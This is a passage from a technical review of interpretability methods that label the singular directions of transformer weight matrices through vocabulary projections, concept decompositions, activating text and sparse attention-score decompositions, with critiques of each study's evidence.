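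*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) instead removes the leading one, four or eight singular directions of W_U and compares the resulting token lists with the unfiltered one. To turn a write direction into tokens, it subtracts the average coordinate, multiplies by the final gain, and applies W_U with or without this filter. It also records how common the listed tokens are. The filtered scores are no longer the true changes in the logits, so it makes sense to report both versions.

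### Why early layers are harder to read

Projecting a write direction through W_U measures only its direct effect on the output. A direction written by layer 2 of a 24-layer model passes through 22 more layers, any of which may read, change or cancel it. It may mainly carry information to a later head, and that information need not correspond to any word.

In the larger models they examined, Elhage and colleagues found that the embeddings and unembeddings were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and that some of these dimensions served only one of the two. This leaves plenty of room for directions outside those dimensions, which produce very small scores for every token. A list of the ten highest-scoring tokens for such a direction doesn't show that the scores are negligible, but comparing their size with the scores of random directions would.

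Stream vectors in early layers may also represent the same information along different directions from those the unembedding expects. The tuned lens tries to correct this. For each layer l, it learns a matrix A_l and a vector b_l that translate the stream at that layer into the form the final layer uses:

logits = W_U Norm(A_l x + b_l).

The logit lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to an intermediate stream vector. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a translator with matrix A_l and bias b_l. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the tuned lens as more faithful, especially in early layers. To read a write direction u with the tuned lens, one can project A_l u and omit b_l, because u is a change to the stream rather than a complete state.

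Reading weights loses part of its appeal this way, because the translator has to be trained on activations and the result depends on the texts used. A flexible translator may also learn to predict what later layers usually do, so the words it lists would reflect those layers as well as the direction. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) limits this risk by letting the translator only rescale and shift each coordinate, and uses this version to check its results on function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to the stream. As the title indicates, such vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens doesn't decode them, so an unreadable direction may still be important.

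### Describing a direction as a sum of concepts

A list of the closest words can also miss a combination of concepts. If a direction means "a red apple" and the dictionary has entries for "red" and "apple" but not for the two together, the list may contain only fruits or only shades of red. Gentile and colleagues try to solve this for CLIP with SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), which describes each singular vector as a weighted sum of a few text concepts.

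CLIP's image model ends in a projection to a space shared with captions, so any phrase can serve as a label even though the model has no output vocabulary. SITH applies the final normalisation and this projection to a singular vector. It then subtracts the average image vector from the result and the average text vector from the concept vectors, because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the space. The method needs no images to find the directions, but their labels depend slightly on image data because the average image vector comes from a large image collection.

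The concepts come from ConceptNet, a multilingual database with about 1.35 million entries. An algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit) selects them one at a time:

1. Start with the whole singular vector as the part still to be explained, called the residual r.
2. Score every concept g by its dot product with r, plus λ times its average similarity to the concepts already chosen.
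3. Add the concept with the highest score.
4. Refit the weights of all the chosen concepts so that their sum comes as close as possible to the singular vector, without allowing negative weights.
5. Subtract this sum from the singular vector to get the new residual, and repeat until there are K concepts.

With λ = 0, this is non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit, an existing method that optimises only for accuracy. A larger λ favours concepts that are related to each other. Gentile and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.3 and K = 5. For the strongest write direction of one head in the last layer, the result was "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). The other leading directions of this head also concern colours.

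They scored the descriptions on fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between the original vector and the one rebuilt from its concepts. Interpretability is GPT-5-mini's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the concepts fit together. Taking the closest concepts gave coherent lists with low fidelity, and adding more concepts barely raised it. Matching pursuit without the coherence term had high fidelity but mixed unrelated concepts. COMP came close to the better of these two methods on each measure. Even 50 concepts did not rebuild every vector perfectly. Fidelity was lower for read directions and in earlier layers, which fits the problems with early layers described above.

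The interpretability rating is partly circular, since COMP chooses concepts that are similar to one another and GPT-5-mini then rates how similar they are. Some descriptions also include concepts that don't fit, such as "triple negative breast cancer" in one for light red. With 1.35 million concepts to choose from, even a meaningless direction may get a passable description, so it would help to know how random directions score.

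In a more practical test of whether the missing part matters, Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of the last layer with their rebuilt versions, and CLIP's accuracy on several image classification tasks hardly fell. They also used the descriptions to edit the model. With GPT-5-mini, they identified which of the 4,096 write directions in the last four layers had descriptions related to backgrounds or locations, then set the singular values of those directions to zero. They tested the edited model on Waterbirds, a set of images in which birds appear against misleading backgrounds.

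Other experiments scaled singular values up or down by their relevance to a classification task, or suppressed directions related to unsafe content. The table gives percentages. For the unsafe queries, they show how often the matching safe item was among the first ten results.

| Edit | Test | Original | SITH | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove backgrounds | Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 82.7 | 72.0 |
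| Remove backgrounds | Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 70.6 | 45.1 |
| Rescale by relevance | Flowers | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.4 |
| Rescale by relevance | Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Rescale by relevance | Textures | 50.1 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| Suppress unsafe content | Unsafe text query | 29.3 | 29.5 | – |
| Suppress unsafe content | Unsafe image query | 38.9 | 40.4 | – |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the descriptions identify background directions, because removing the same number of directions at random made the model slightly worse. Removing entire heads based on TextSpan's descriptions gave 81.8% accuracy overall and 68.0% for the worst group, so describing whole heads was already enough to get most of the gain. The improvements in classification are small but consistent.

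The safety edit had very little effect. Safe-CLIP, a model trained to avoid unsafe content, scored 46.3% and 62.3% on the same unsafe queries, though it started from a different version of CLIP. Safe-CLIP did worse than the edited model on safe queries.

Like Dar and colleagues, Gentile and colleagues decomposed the changes caused by fine-tuning. The original singular vectors stayed largely the same, while most directions in the difference between the old and new weights matched the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model fine-tuned on flowers, these directions included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

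### Decomposing the unembedding matrix itself

The unembedding W_U needs no further translation. It has one row per token, so its left singular vectors are already lists of token scores, and its right singular vectors are the corresponding directions in the residual stream. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) read the highest-scoring tokens of the first 30 left singular vectors in three open-weight models and argued that these tokens reveal what the models learned from.

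| Model | First singular value | Second singular value | Mean coherence | Tokens in the most coherent lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 0.14 | punctuation and common short words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 0.39 | English words with the old long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

Coherence here is the average cosine similarity between the unembedding vectors of a list's top 20 tokens. It measures how similarly the model treats the tokens, which may be because they share a script or a function in a sentence. Miyashita acknowledges this and labels the lists by inspection.

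Some of the labels fit their lists well. One GPT-OSS list begins with "Instances", "Arguments", "Dependencies" and "Errors", which are clearly software terms. A Gemma list with "Ironically", "needlessly" and "inevitably" consists mostly of adverbs that express a judgement. Other labels are doubtful. Miyashita describes another GPT-OSS list as attribute and category nouns, but it contains "Colours", "Dressing" and "Spill" alongside the fragments "Frequ", "Perman" and "Stabil", and its coherence is only 0.10. The list labelled as formal specification vocabulary includes "VALID" and "REQUIRED", but also "SOME". All its tokens are in capitals, which would be a simpler explanation for why they appear together.

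The Gemma result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Three of Gemma's first six singular vectors give lists of words such as "itſelf" and "Monſieur", and six of the fifteen tokens printed for the first vector appear in both other lists. The three directions are perpendicular, so they must differ in a way the label "historical spelling" doesn't capture. The difference might show up further down the lists or at their negative ends, which Miyashita did not examine.

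Miyashita's calculation also omits two of the corrections described above, the subtraction of the average token vector and the final gain. Without the subtraction, if all 256,000 vectors in Gemma's vocabulary share a component, it will dominate the first singular value, even though raising all logits equally doesn't affect the prediction. Nearly all tokens would then have scores of the same sign, and since that sign is arbitrary, the "top" tokens might be those with the weakest scores. This could explain why the first singular value is so much larger than the second in Gemma and Qwen. Miyashita argues that only the direction of the normalised stream vector matters, but the gain changes that direction before the vector reaches the unembedding.

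Miyashita infers from the long-s words that Gemma's training data contained a large amount of text printed before the nineteenth century. The words must have been common enough in the data used to build the vocabulary to get their own tokens. But they could have been rare in the training itself, since rare tokens receive similar updates and may end up with similar vectors. Miyashita gives much the same explanation for glitch tokens, which cause erratic output because they rarely or never appeared in training. The weights alone can't show whether the long-s words were common or rare in training.

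To find glitch tokens, Miyashita adds up the absolute values of each token's components along all the singular directions, which essentially measures the length of the token's vector. In GPT-OSS-120B, this method flagged 9,819 tokens, including one well-known glitch token and many strings from Chinese gambling spam. The method is useful for listing candidates, but nobody has yet measured how many of them cause problems.

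Miyashita also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Gemma's lists barely changed, while several of Qwen's switched from brackets and punctuation to words in various languages. Some Qwen lists contained offensive vocabulary both before and after this training. Miyashita withheld the lists but offers them to researchers on request, so readers can't check the labels from the paper alone. A model needs unembedding vectors for offensive words to recognise or quote them, so their presence doesn't show that it tends to produce them.

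*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) makes both corrections, folding the gain into W_U and removing the average over the vocabulary. The square of each singular value is then the sum of all the tokens' squared scores along that direction, with every token counted equally. Thousands of tokens that hardly ever appear in text can therefore produce a large singular value. The paper's main finding is that the directions with the smallest singular values have an outsized role in prediction. Miyashita's lists cover only the first 30 directions, out of 2,304 in Gemma and 2,880 in GPT-OSS.

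## Which heads and layers yield readable directions?

In 2022, two researchers examined by hand the first 40 singular directions of the MLP input matrix, W_in, in each of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, 960 directions in all. They projected each direction onto the vocabulary and counted it as readable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one theme. They rejected directions that clearly mixed several themes, and usually also those with noisy token lists or very vague themes, which were most common in early layers. The work took about six hours, or a little over 20 seconds per direction.

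The share of readable directions rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Within a layer, the first direction was usually unreadable because its top tokens were just very common or very rare. The directions after it were the most readable, and the share then fell towards the fortieth. The researchers looked less systematically at later directions and concluded that MLP directions tend to have no visible theme by about the hundredth.

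### GPT-3 as a labeller

The researchers estimated that labelling 50 directions from every OV matrix in GPT-2 medium by hand, 19,200 in total, would take about 100 hours. They instead gave the token lists to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They first prompted it to name what most of the words had in common or to answer that they had no shared meaning. GPT-3 tended to produce spurious themes for meaningless lists, so they used a second prompt, the verifier, to check whether the proposed theme fitted. A direction counted as readable only if it passed both steps.

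Among the first 30 MLP directions in each layer of GPT-2 small, medium and large, the readable share typically rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. The small model reached roughly the same level as the large one. In GPT-2 medium, the share kept climbing for W_in but peaked in the middle layers for W_out. All three models showed at least a slight drop near the final layer.

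Thirty directions is a small sample. If half the directions in a matrix were readable on average, the readable share in a sample of 30 would fall outside 41–59% about one time in three. An increase from 45% to 85% is much too large to be chance, but chance may well explain differences between neighbouring layers.

Within a layer, readability declined for later directions when they were labeled by hand, but stayed at about 70–80% from the first direction to the thirtieth when GPT-3 labeled them. The researchers called this a major inconsistency and didn't explain it. The two sets of labels don't cover the same directions, since the hand labels come from one type of matrix in one model, while GPT-3's come from both MLP matrices in three models.

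The prompt may also have contributed. Its first worked example is a list of 15 very common words and punctuation marks, including "the", "and" and an opening bracket. The answer given is that most are prepositions, though only five are. Lists like this are typical of the first direction, which the researchers rejected when labelling by hand, but the example taught GPT-3 to accept them. This could explain why GPT-3 didn't rate the first direction lower, but not why it found no decline later on.

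### Themes in heads and MLP layers

The researchers gave examples for OV matrices but no overall count, so the share of readable directions can't be compared with the MLP results. In GPT-2 medium, a late head often had one broad theme, with each direction covering a different part of it.

| Head | Broad theme | Themes of individual directions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, head 5 | law | lawsuits, prisons, insurance, marriage |
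| Layer 22, head 10 | reading, writing and media | writing, recordings, newspapers, Twitter |
| Layer 22, head 15 | organisations and groups | playing, performers and film-makers, teams |
| Layer 22, head 8 | places | countries, cities, but also operating systems |
| Layer 22, head 3 | none | frost, rain, the undead, dogs |

Not every late head was like this. Several directions of head 2 in layer 22 responded to punctuation patterns, and others had no visible theme.

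Each MLP direction usually had one theme, but the directions of a single MLP layer covered a wider mix of subjects than those of an attention head, including politics and online business. This is likely because each layer of GPT-2 medium has 16 heads to share its themes but only one MLP. MLP directions also stayed readable further down the ranking by singular value, whereas OV directions often became less readable from around the thirtieth of 64.

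In early layers, the readable directions reflected the form of words more than their meaning. Some picked out adverbs ending in "-ly", pronouns, numbers or fragments of words. Other directions had very loose themes, such as words that tend to appear in sports articles, and were hard to classify as readable or not.

The two ends of a direction often had related themes and sometimes opposite ones, such as fire and ice. The first direction, however, nearly always had the most common tokens at one end and the rarest at the other. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) reports that in GPT-2 small, rare strings such as "SPONSORED" have the longest embedding vectors, while "for", "in" and "at" have some of the shortest. This may help explain the pattern, because a direction close to the average embedding would then sort tokens partly by how common they are.

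Brown found a similar pattern in VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. The first direction was consistently less interpretable than the others and tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share.

QK matrices gave much poorer token lists than OV or MLP matrices, perhaps because attention often depends on grammar or position rather than topic.

### Heads in other models

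Molina examined all 12 heads in the first, sixth and last layers of GPT-2 small. None of the OV matrices in the first layer had readable directions. In the sixth layer one did, with terms from politics and chemistry, and in the last layer nine did. This rise is steeper than in the MLP layers, but it is based on one person's judgement and only three layers.

Molina translated both the read and the write directions, which shows how a head maps inputs to outputs. In the last layer, a head associated with jobs and industries had pairs such as "Dairy" and "USDA" (the US Department of Agriculture), or "trading" and "Sales". Other heads covered gender, place names, people's names, or letters and numbers. One head wrote much the same words as it read.

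A head with unreadable directions may still do something recognisable. When Molina passed whole words through the first layer's OV matrices, most heads seemed to preserve the word. For example, "time" gave "time" and "Time". However, the test added each head's output to the word's embedding before finding the closest tokens, which makes the original word more likely to rank first.

In these studies, researchers looked at a list and then decided on a theme. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) instead began by finding out when each head in Llama 2-7B is active. They measured how much each head contributed to the residual stream on ordinary web text, code, arithmetic and several languages. Some heads that contributed little on web text were important for code or for languages other than English.

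They then projected the write directions of four of these specialised heads. One of the code heads (layer 17, head 25) had separate directions for Apple products, Java terms, Android terms, and variable names such as "userId" and "className". The other code head had a direction for forms of "return", including a Chinese character with that meaning. The projections for one of the non-English heads included Cyrillic and Chinese characters and Italian and French words.

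This is stronger evidence than a coherent list alone, because the head's activity independently indicated what the list should contain. The remaining head fits less well. It was active on non-English text, but the words listed for one of its directions were connected with Australia, such as "Sydney" and "Queensland". Ferrando and Voita printed only ten directions, so these examples can't show how many specialised heads are readable.

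Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also chose heads by what they do. Their prompts make a false statement and then ask for the fact, as in "The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Some heads push the model towards copying "Indonesian", and others towards "English". The table shows the paper's findings on the OV directions of six such heads in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers.

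| Layer and head | Favours | Words listed for its directions |
|---|---|---|
| 15, head 17 | the copy | mostly grammatical, with little meaning |
| 16, head 17 | the copy | hard to interpret |
| 19, head 31 | the copy | some US geography, various materials |
| 20, head 18 | the fact | places and languages |
| 21, head 7 | the fact | food, clothing and hobbies |
| 24, head 5 | depends on the subject | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

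Campregher and colleagues conclude that heads favouring the fact have more coherent lists. But the three heads that favour the copy are also in the three earliest layers, and the lists become more readable with depth, as they do in other models. Six heads are too few to tell whether the difference comes from what a head favours or from its depth.

The lists match the heads' behaviour only some of the time. Head 18 in layer 20 mattered most when the answer was a place or a language, which fits the words in its list. Head 7 in layer 21 mattered most for organisations, which don't appear among its themes. Head 5 in layer 24 favoured the copy when the answer was a place and the fact when it was a language, a difference that can't be predicted from its list. The materials listed for head 31 in layer 19 include "aluminum", "algae" and "almond", which all begin with "al", so this direction may reflect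 spelling more than meaning.

Campregher and colleagues found that the heads favouring the fact mainly suppress copying of any kind. When the prompt stated the correct fact, strengthening these heads made the model less likely to repeat it. A list of place names shows that such a head affects those names, but not whether it makes them more or less likely.

Gentile and colleagues limited their main analysis of CLIP to the last four of 24 layers. Besides the colours described earlier, they found directions for winter scenes, Californian beaches and things that come in pairs, such as "comedy duos". To check the descriptions without relying on the concept list, they retrieved the most similar images to each direction from a large collection and had a vision-language model rate how well these matched the description. The scores were high in all four layers and highest in the last.

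### Are early directions meaningless?

In almost all of this work, directions in later layers are more readable. This may be because early directions have no clear meaning, or because their meaning is hard to express in the output vocabulary.

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how well the vocabulary describes write directions in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers. They added a write direction to the residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting changes in the logits with those predicted from the unembedding matrix. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured and predicted changes, which is 1 if both put all tokens in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

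| Layers (counting from 0) | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six MLP layers, a direction's token list predicts almost nothing about its effect on the output, so even a coherent list would be a poor guide to what the direction does. The high correlation for the last MLP is unsurprising, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after it. The last attention layer still has an MLP after it, which may be why its correlation is lower. For attention, the correlation doesn't rise steadily with depth, and it is higher in layers 9–12 than in layers 18–24.

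These numbers don't apply exactly to the other studies, because Manvi and Tajreen split each matrix into blocks of columns and decomposed the blocks separately, and they used the output matrix of a whole attention layer instead of each head's OV matrix. Their test also did not cover read directions, which the hand labels for W_in described. Still, it shows that unreadable lists in early layers are at least partly due to the limits of the vocabulary, so they are not good evidence that the directions are meaningless.

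### Labels from activating text

Another way to label a direction is to run text through the model, find the passages where the residual stream points most strongly along that direction, and ask a language model what they have in common. Unlike analyzing the weights alone, this requires data, but it doesn't rely on the vocabulary matrices and so avoids their problems in early layers.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, labeled directions in all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. They took the top three directions on the query side and the key side of each QK matrix, and the top three read directions of each OV matrix, and treated the two ends of every direction separately. They scanned five million tokens of text and generated each label from the 16 strongest examples.

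Each label's F1 score measures how well the label predicted which of 28 further examples activated the direction. Eight activated it and 20, chosen at random, did not. F1 combines the share of the label's picks that were correct with the share of the eight that it picked, and a perfect label scores 1. The table shows some of the published examples.

| Layer and head | Side | Label, shortened | F1 |
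|---|---|---|---|
| 2, head 11 | query | years and numbers | 0.96 |
| 2, head 11 | key | "pre" and "post" | 1.00 |
| 2, head 11 | OV read | start dates and durations | 1.00 |
| 6, head 29 | query | pronouns referring to people | 0.93 |
| 6, head 29 | key | the word "he" | 1.00 |
| 11, head 25 | query | festivals, especially Christmas | 0.96 |
| 11, head 25 | key | months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |
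| 11, head 25 | OV read | Christmas and related holidays | 0.93 |
| 11, head 25 | OV read | pumpkin spice and Halloween | 0.96 |

Head 25 in layer 11 is the clearest case because its labels fit together. The query and key labels suggest that words about holidays attend to other words about holidays, and the OV labels suggest that the head then passes on holiday-related information. In one example, "pumpkin" attended strongly to an earlier "Halloween", and this attention weakened when Cho and colleagues removed the corresponding term from the QK matrix. The head also has directions related to locations.

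Head 11 in layer 2 has labels with nearly perfect scores, which suggests that at least some early directions have a recognisable meaning. But these are selected examples, and many directions in the full set scored zero, meaning that the label picked out none of the eight activating examples. Cho and colleagues suggest that such directions may represent something too abstract for a label based on the wording of the text. These directions may also mix several themes or have none.

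The method could also be a cause. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so its strongest examples can represent it fairly well. A singular direction has a nonzero value on nearly every token, so 16 extreme cases may not be typical of the rest.

A mid-range F1 score such as 0.4 is well above the 0.143 that Cho and colleagues give for random guessing, but it is no better than the score from answering "yes" for all 28 examples. That strategy would find all eight positive examples and be right 29% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.44.

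### Why a good label is weak evidence

Cho and colleagues themselves warn that high scores don't show that singular directions are meaningful, because the same labelling method also produces plausible labels for random features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives the most direct evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, and measured how well the labels predicted where the features were active.

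Scores for trained and random weights were similar in the larger models and differed more in the smallest ones. Scores dropped almost to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred, so that the model could no longer match its occurrences.

The random models may score well because even a random network passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can therefore find features that respond to a single word, which are easy to label. Features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The scores don't reflect this difference, because a label like "the word 'he'" can score as well as one for an abstract concept.

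*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stays frozen at random values. The frozen versions were only 3–8% worse at identifying a concept from five features at a time.

These results concern SAE features, not singular vectors, but they affect how to read the Llama examples. Two of the three perfect QK scores belong to the labels "'pre' and 'post'" and "the word 'he'", which are the kind a random network could produce. The holiday labels are more convincing because they cover many different words. Even so, "Christmas" and "Halloween" probably have similar embeddings, so a random direction might respond to both. One could test this by applying the same procedure to random directions in Llama and to the singular directions of a copy with random weights.

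In the 2022 study of GPT-2, the researchers also projected the singular vectors of random Gaussian matrices onto the model's vocabulary and saw no themes. Token lists seem better than activating text for telling learned directions from random ones, probably because a random direction gives a list of unrelated tokens, while the passages that activate it may still share a word. But the researchers judged the random lists by eye and reported no GPT-3 scores for them, so their results don't show how many of the 80–90% of late directions that GPT-3 labeled readable were false positives.

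They also acknowledged that they had no correct answers to compare their labels with, that many of their own judgements were debatable, and that they sometimes preferred GPT-3's. GPT-3 was sensitive to the examples in its prompt, and if one was about fire, it tended to label other lists as being about fire too. The verifier's examples were also questionable. One treats a list containing "feather", "flying", "Wings" and "Balloon" as having no shared meaning.

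Human labellers can also read too much into a list, since someone looking for a connection can find one among almost any 15 words. A fairer test would mix lists from trained and random matrices and have several people label them without knowing which is which.

Gaussian matrices are also a weak control, because a trained head's directions may lie in a part of the residual stream where related tokens are close together. Almost any direction in that part would then have a theme. A stricter control would label random mixtures of one trained head's singular vectors. If the mixtures were as readable as the singular vectors, the themes would be a property of the head as a whole rather than of the specific directions found by the decomposition.

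## Can the QK matrix show what a head attends to?

When researchers labelled GPT-2's singular directions in 2022, they got much poorer token lists from QK matrices than from OV or MLP matrices. This is to be expected, since a QK matrix writes nothing. It only has to measure a property of two tokens that determines whether one attends to the other, and there may be no word for that property.

Some heads in GPT-2 small show how this happens. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one, whatever it is, so they need information about position. Duplicate-token heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token, which means comparing the two tokens in nearly every respect, so no single direction corresponds to a particular topic. Name-mover heads copy names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they attend from the final "to" back to "Mary".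 The word "to" has no particular connection to "Mary", so the match depends on information that earlier layers have added at the two positions, which need not resemble any word's embedding.

Key-side directions may also respond to how informative a word is. Cho and colleagues measured the informativeness of 800 words by how far each one moved Llama 3.2-1B's answers to 150 questions from the average answer. Words that moved the answers more, such as the names of famous people, tended to have larger components along the leading key-side directions, though such words need not share a topic.

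### Matched tests on two tokens

A token list also covers only one side of a QK term. Each term σ_i (u_i · x_s)(v_i · x_t) of the attention score depends on two tokens and is large only if both dot products are. In the Llama head that connects holiday words, the query and key sides respond to similar tokens, but in other cases they can differ. The query side might respond to verbs and the key side to nouns that could be their subjects, and neither word list would make much sense without the other.

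In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) proposed that each left singular vector of the QK matrix and the corresponding right singular vector are a pair of interacting feature directions. They studied image models, in which the tokens are patches of a picture.

The weights alone determine a head's tests, of which there are up to 64 in GPT-2. But which test determines a particular attention score depends on the two tokens. For this reason, much of the later work involves running the model and breaking down individual attention scores. Unlike analyzing the weights alone, this requires input text, though a single sentence can be enough.

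### Which terms make up a score

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, broke down GPT-2 small's attention scores on 256 sentences like the one about Mary and John. Predicting the missing name is called indirect object identification, after the name's grammatical role. They hypothesized that a head doing a specific job relies on only a few of its 64 terms, which they call sparse decomposition. They counted a head as active when it gave more than half of its attention to one token, but excluded cases where that token was the first in the text, because heads usually attend there when they aren't contributing anything.

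Terms can be positive or negative, so many cancel. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less and kept the others, which are always the largest positive ones. If a head had terms of 10, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would add to −1 and be discarded, leaving 10 and 6. In GPT-2, this rule usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

| Head | Role | Terms in use when the head is active |
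|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 11 | attends to the previous token | mainly one |
| Layer 8, head 6 | steers later heads away from the repeated name | about six, nearly always the same |
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies the missing name | a larger set, with some recurring often |
| Layer 3, head 0 | attends to an earlier copy of the token | spread over many |

These numbers fit the heads' roles. One direction seems to be enough to detect an adjacent position, while matching a token with its copy takes many directions. When the same heads were inactive, they used other terms, which were also consistent from sentence to sentence. The scores were also sparse on 256 excerpts of ordinary text, so the pattern isn't specific to sentences about two names.

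A group of directions can have a clear meaning even if the individual directions have no readable token lists. For head 9 in layer 9, Franco and Crovella measured how much of each token's vector lay within the key-side directions the head was using. This measure cleanly separated the names from all the other words.

The selected terms also help show where a head's information comes from. The residual stream is the sum of what earlier components wrote, so one can calculate how much each component wrote along the directions in use. Many earlier heads seemed to influence the name movers when all 64 directions were included, but head 6 in layer 8 stood out when only the selected ones were. Earlier experiments had already identified that head as important. Franco and Crovella repeated this step backwards from three name-mover heads to build a map of the connections. When they kept only the most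 frequent connections, 52% of the heads on the map belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by intervening in the model, and the map included 69% of that circuit's heads.

### Relative attention

A raw score doesn't determine how much attention a token gets, because softmax compares it with the scores of the other tokens. A term that adds the same amount to every token's score has no effect. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore analysed relative attention, which is a token's score minus the mean score of the others:

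relative attention on t = score(s, t) − mean of score(s, j) over all j ≠ t.

This is still a sum over singular directions. The only change is that v_i now measures the difference between the vector at t and the mean of the other vectors. Suppose a head with three terms is active at "to" and can attend to three words:

| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "Mary" | 9 | 4 | −1 | 12 |
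| Score for "John" | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Score for "store" | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| Relative attention on "Mary" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The second term makes up a third of Mary's score, but only the first term affects the choice of "Mary" over the other words.

A token that gets more than an equal share of attention always has positive relative attention, but positive relative attention doesn't guarantee more than an equal share. With scores of 1, 5 and −9, the first token's score is 3 above the mean of the other two, yet softmax gives it less than 2% of the attention because the second token's score is much higher. Relative attention is a convenient linear substitute for softmax, but it can mislead when the other scores are very uneven.

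Franco and Crovella looked for the smallest set of terms that adds up to the relative attention, then the smallest set of earlier components that accounts for those terms. They also found what they call control signals, which direct a head's attention to the first token and so largely determine whether the head does anything. These signals were on the key side in GPT-2 and the query side in Gemma-2-2B. A list of words would be unlikely to reveal what such a direction does.

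### Circuits for individual prompts

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined the method and named it ACC++. It explains why a head attends to a particular token in four steps:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
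3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention proportion, after softmax.
4. Remove them in that order until the proportion falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

Repeating these steps for the heads that wrote the signals, back through the layers, produces a circuit for a single prompt. This takes one run of the model, with no second prompt for comparison. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the circuits had 154 connections on average, compared with 639 under the 2025 method. In Gemma-2-2B the number fell from 7,086 to 215. Most signals used only one singular direction.

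GPT-2's circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the missing name is the second of the pair. Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" whose automatic label is "second item in a parallel pair", and head 6 in layer 8 writes the same feature at "to". The two match, and head 9 in layer 9 attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the missing name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and the same head depends on more general signals about parallel structure and repetition. Pythia-160M's circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

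The researchers also compared English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits used many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. Closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree was 0.88, though this is based on only six pairs of languages.

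The verbal labels are less certain than the circuits. A language model wrote them after seeing pairs of tokens that strongly activated each signal, and a second step checked whether each label fitted those pairs better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 were interpretable, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The test is a low bar, since random features can also get plausible labels, as Heap and colleagues found for SAEs. The method can also identify an MLP as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

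### Why singular vectors might match features

All of this work assumes that the singular vectors of a QK matrix match the features the head uses, which is far from obvious. A head could detect a feature through a mixture of many singular vectors. Singular vectors are also perpendicular to each other, while features in superposition are not, so it's surprising that several features could match singular vectors at once.

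In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) investigated when singular vectors should match features. They started from the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and learns to reconstruct the list. Each vector stands for a token and is the sum of the directions of the features present, weighted by their strengths. They added an attention head and trained it to attend from tokens with one chosen feature to tokens with another. Training sets the feature directions and the head's weights together, and both are visible, so they can be compared directly.

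With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions, each pair perpendicular to the others. With the head added, the QK matrix had a single large singular value. Its left singular vector matched the feature in the attending token, and its right singular vector matched the feature in the attended token. These two features became perpendicular to all the rest, which moved into the remaining eight dimensions.

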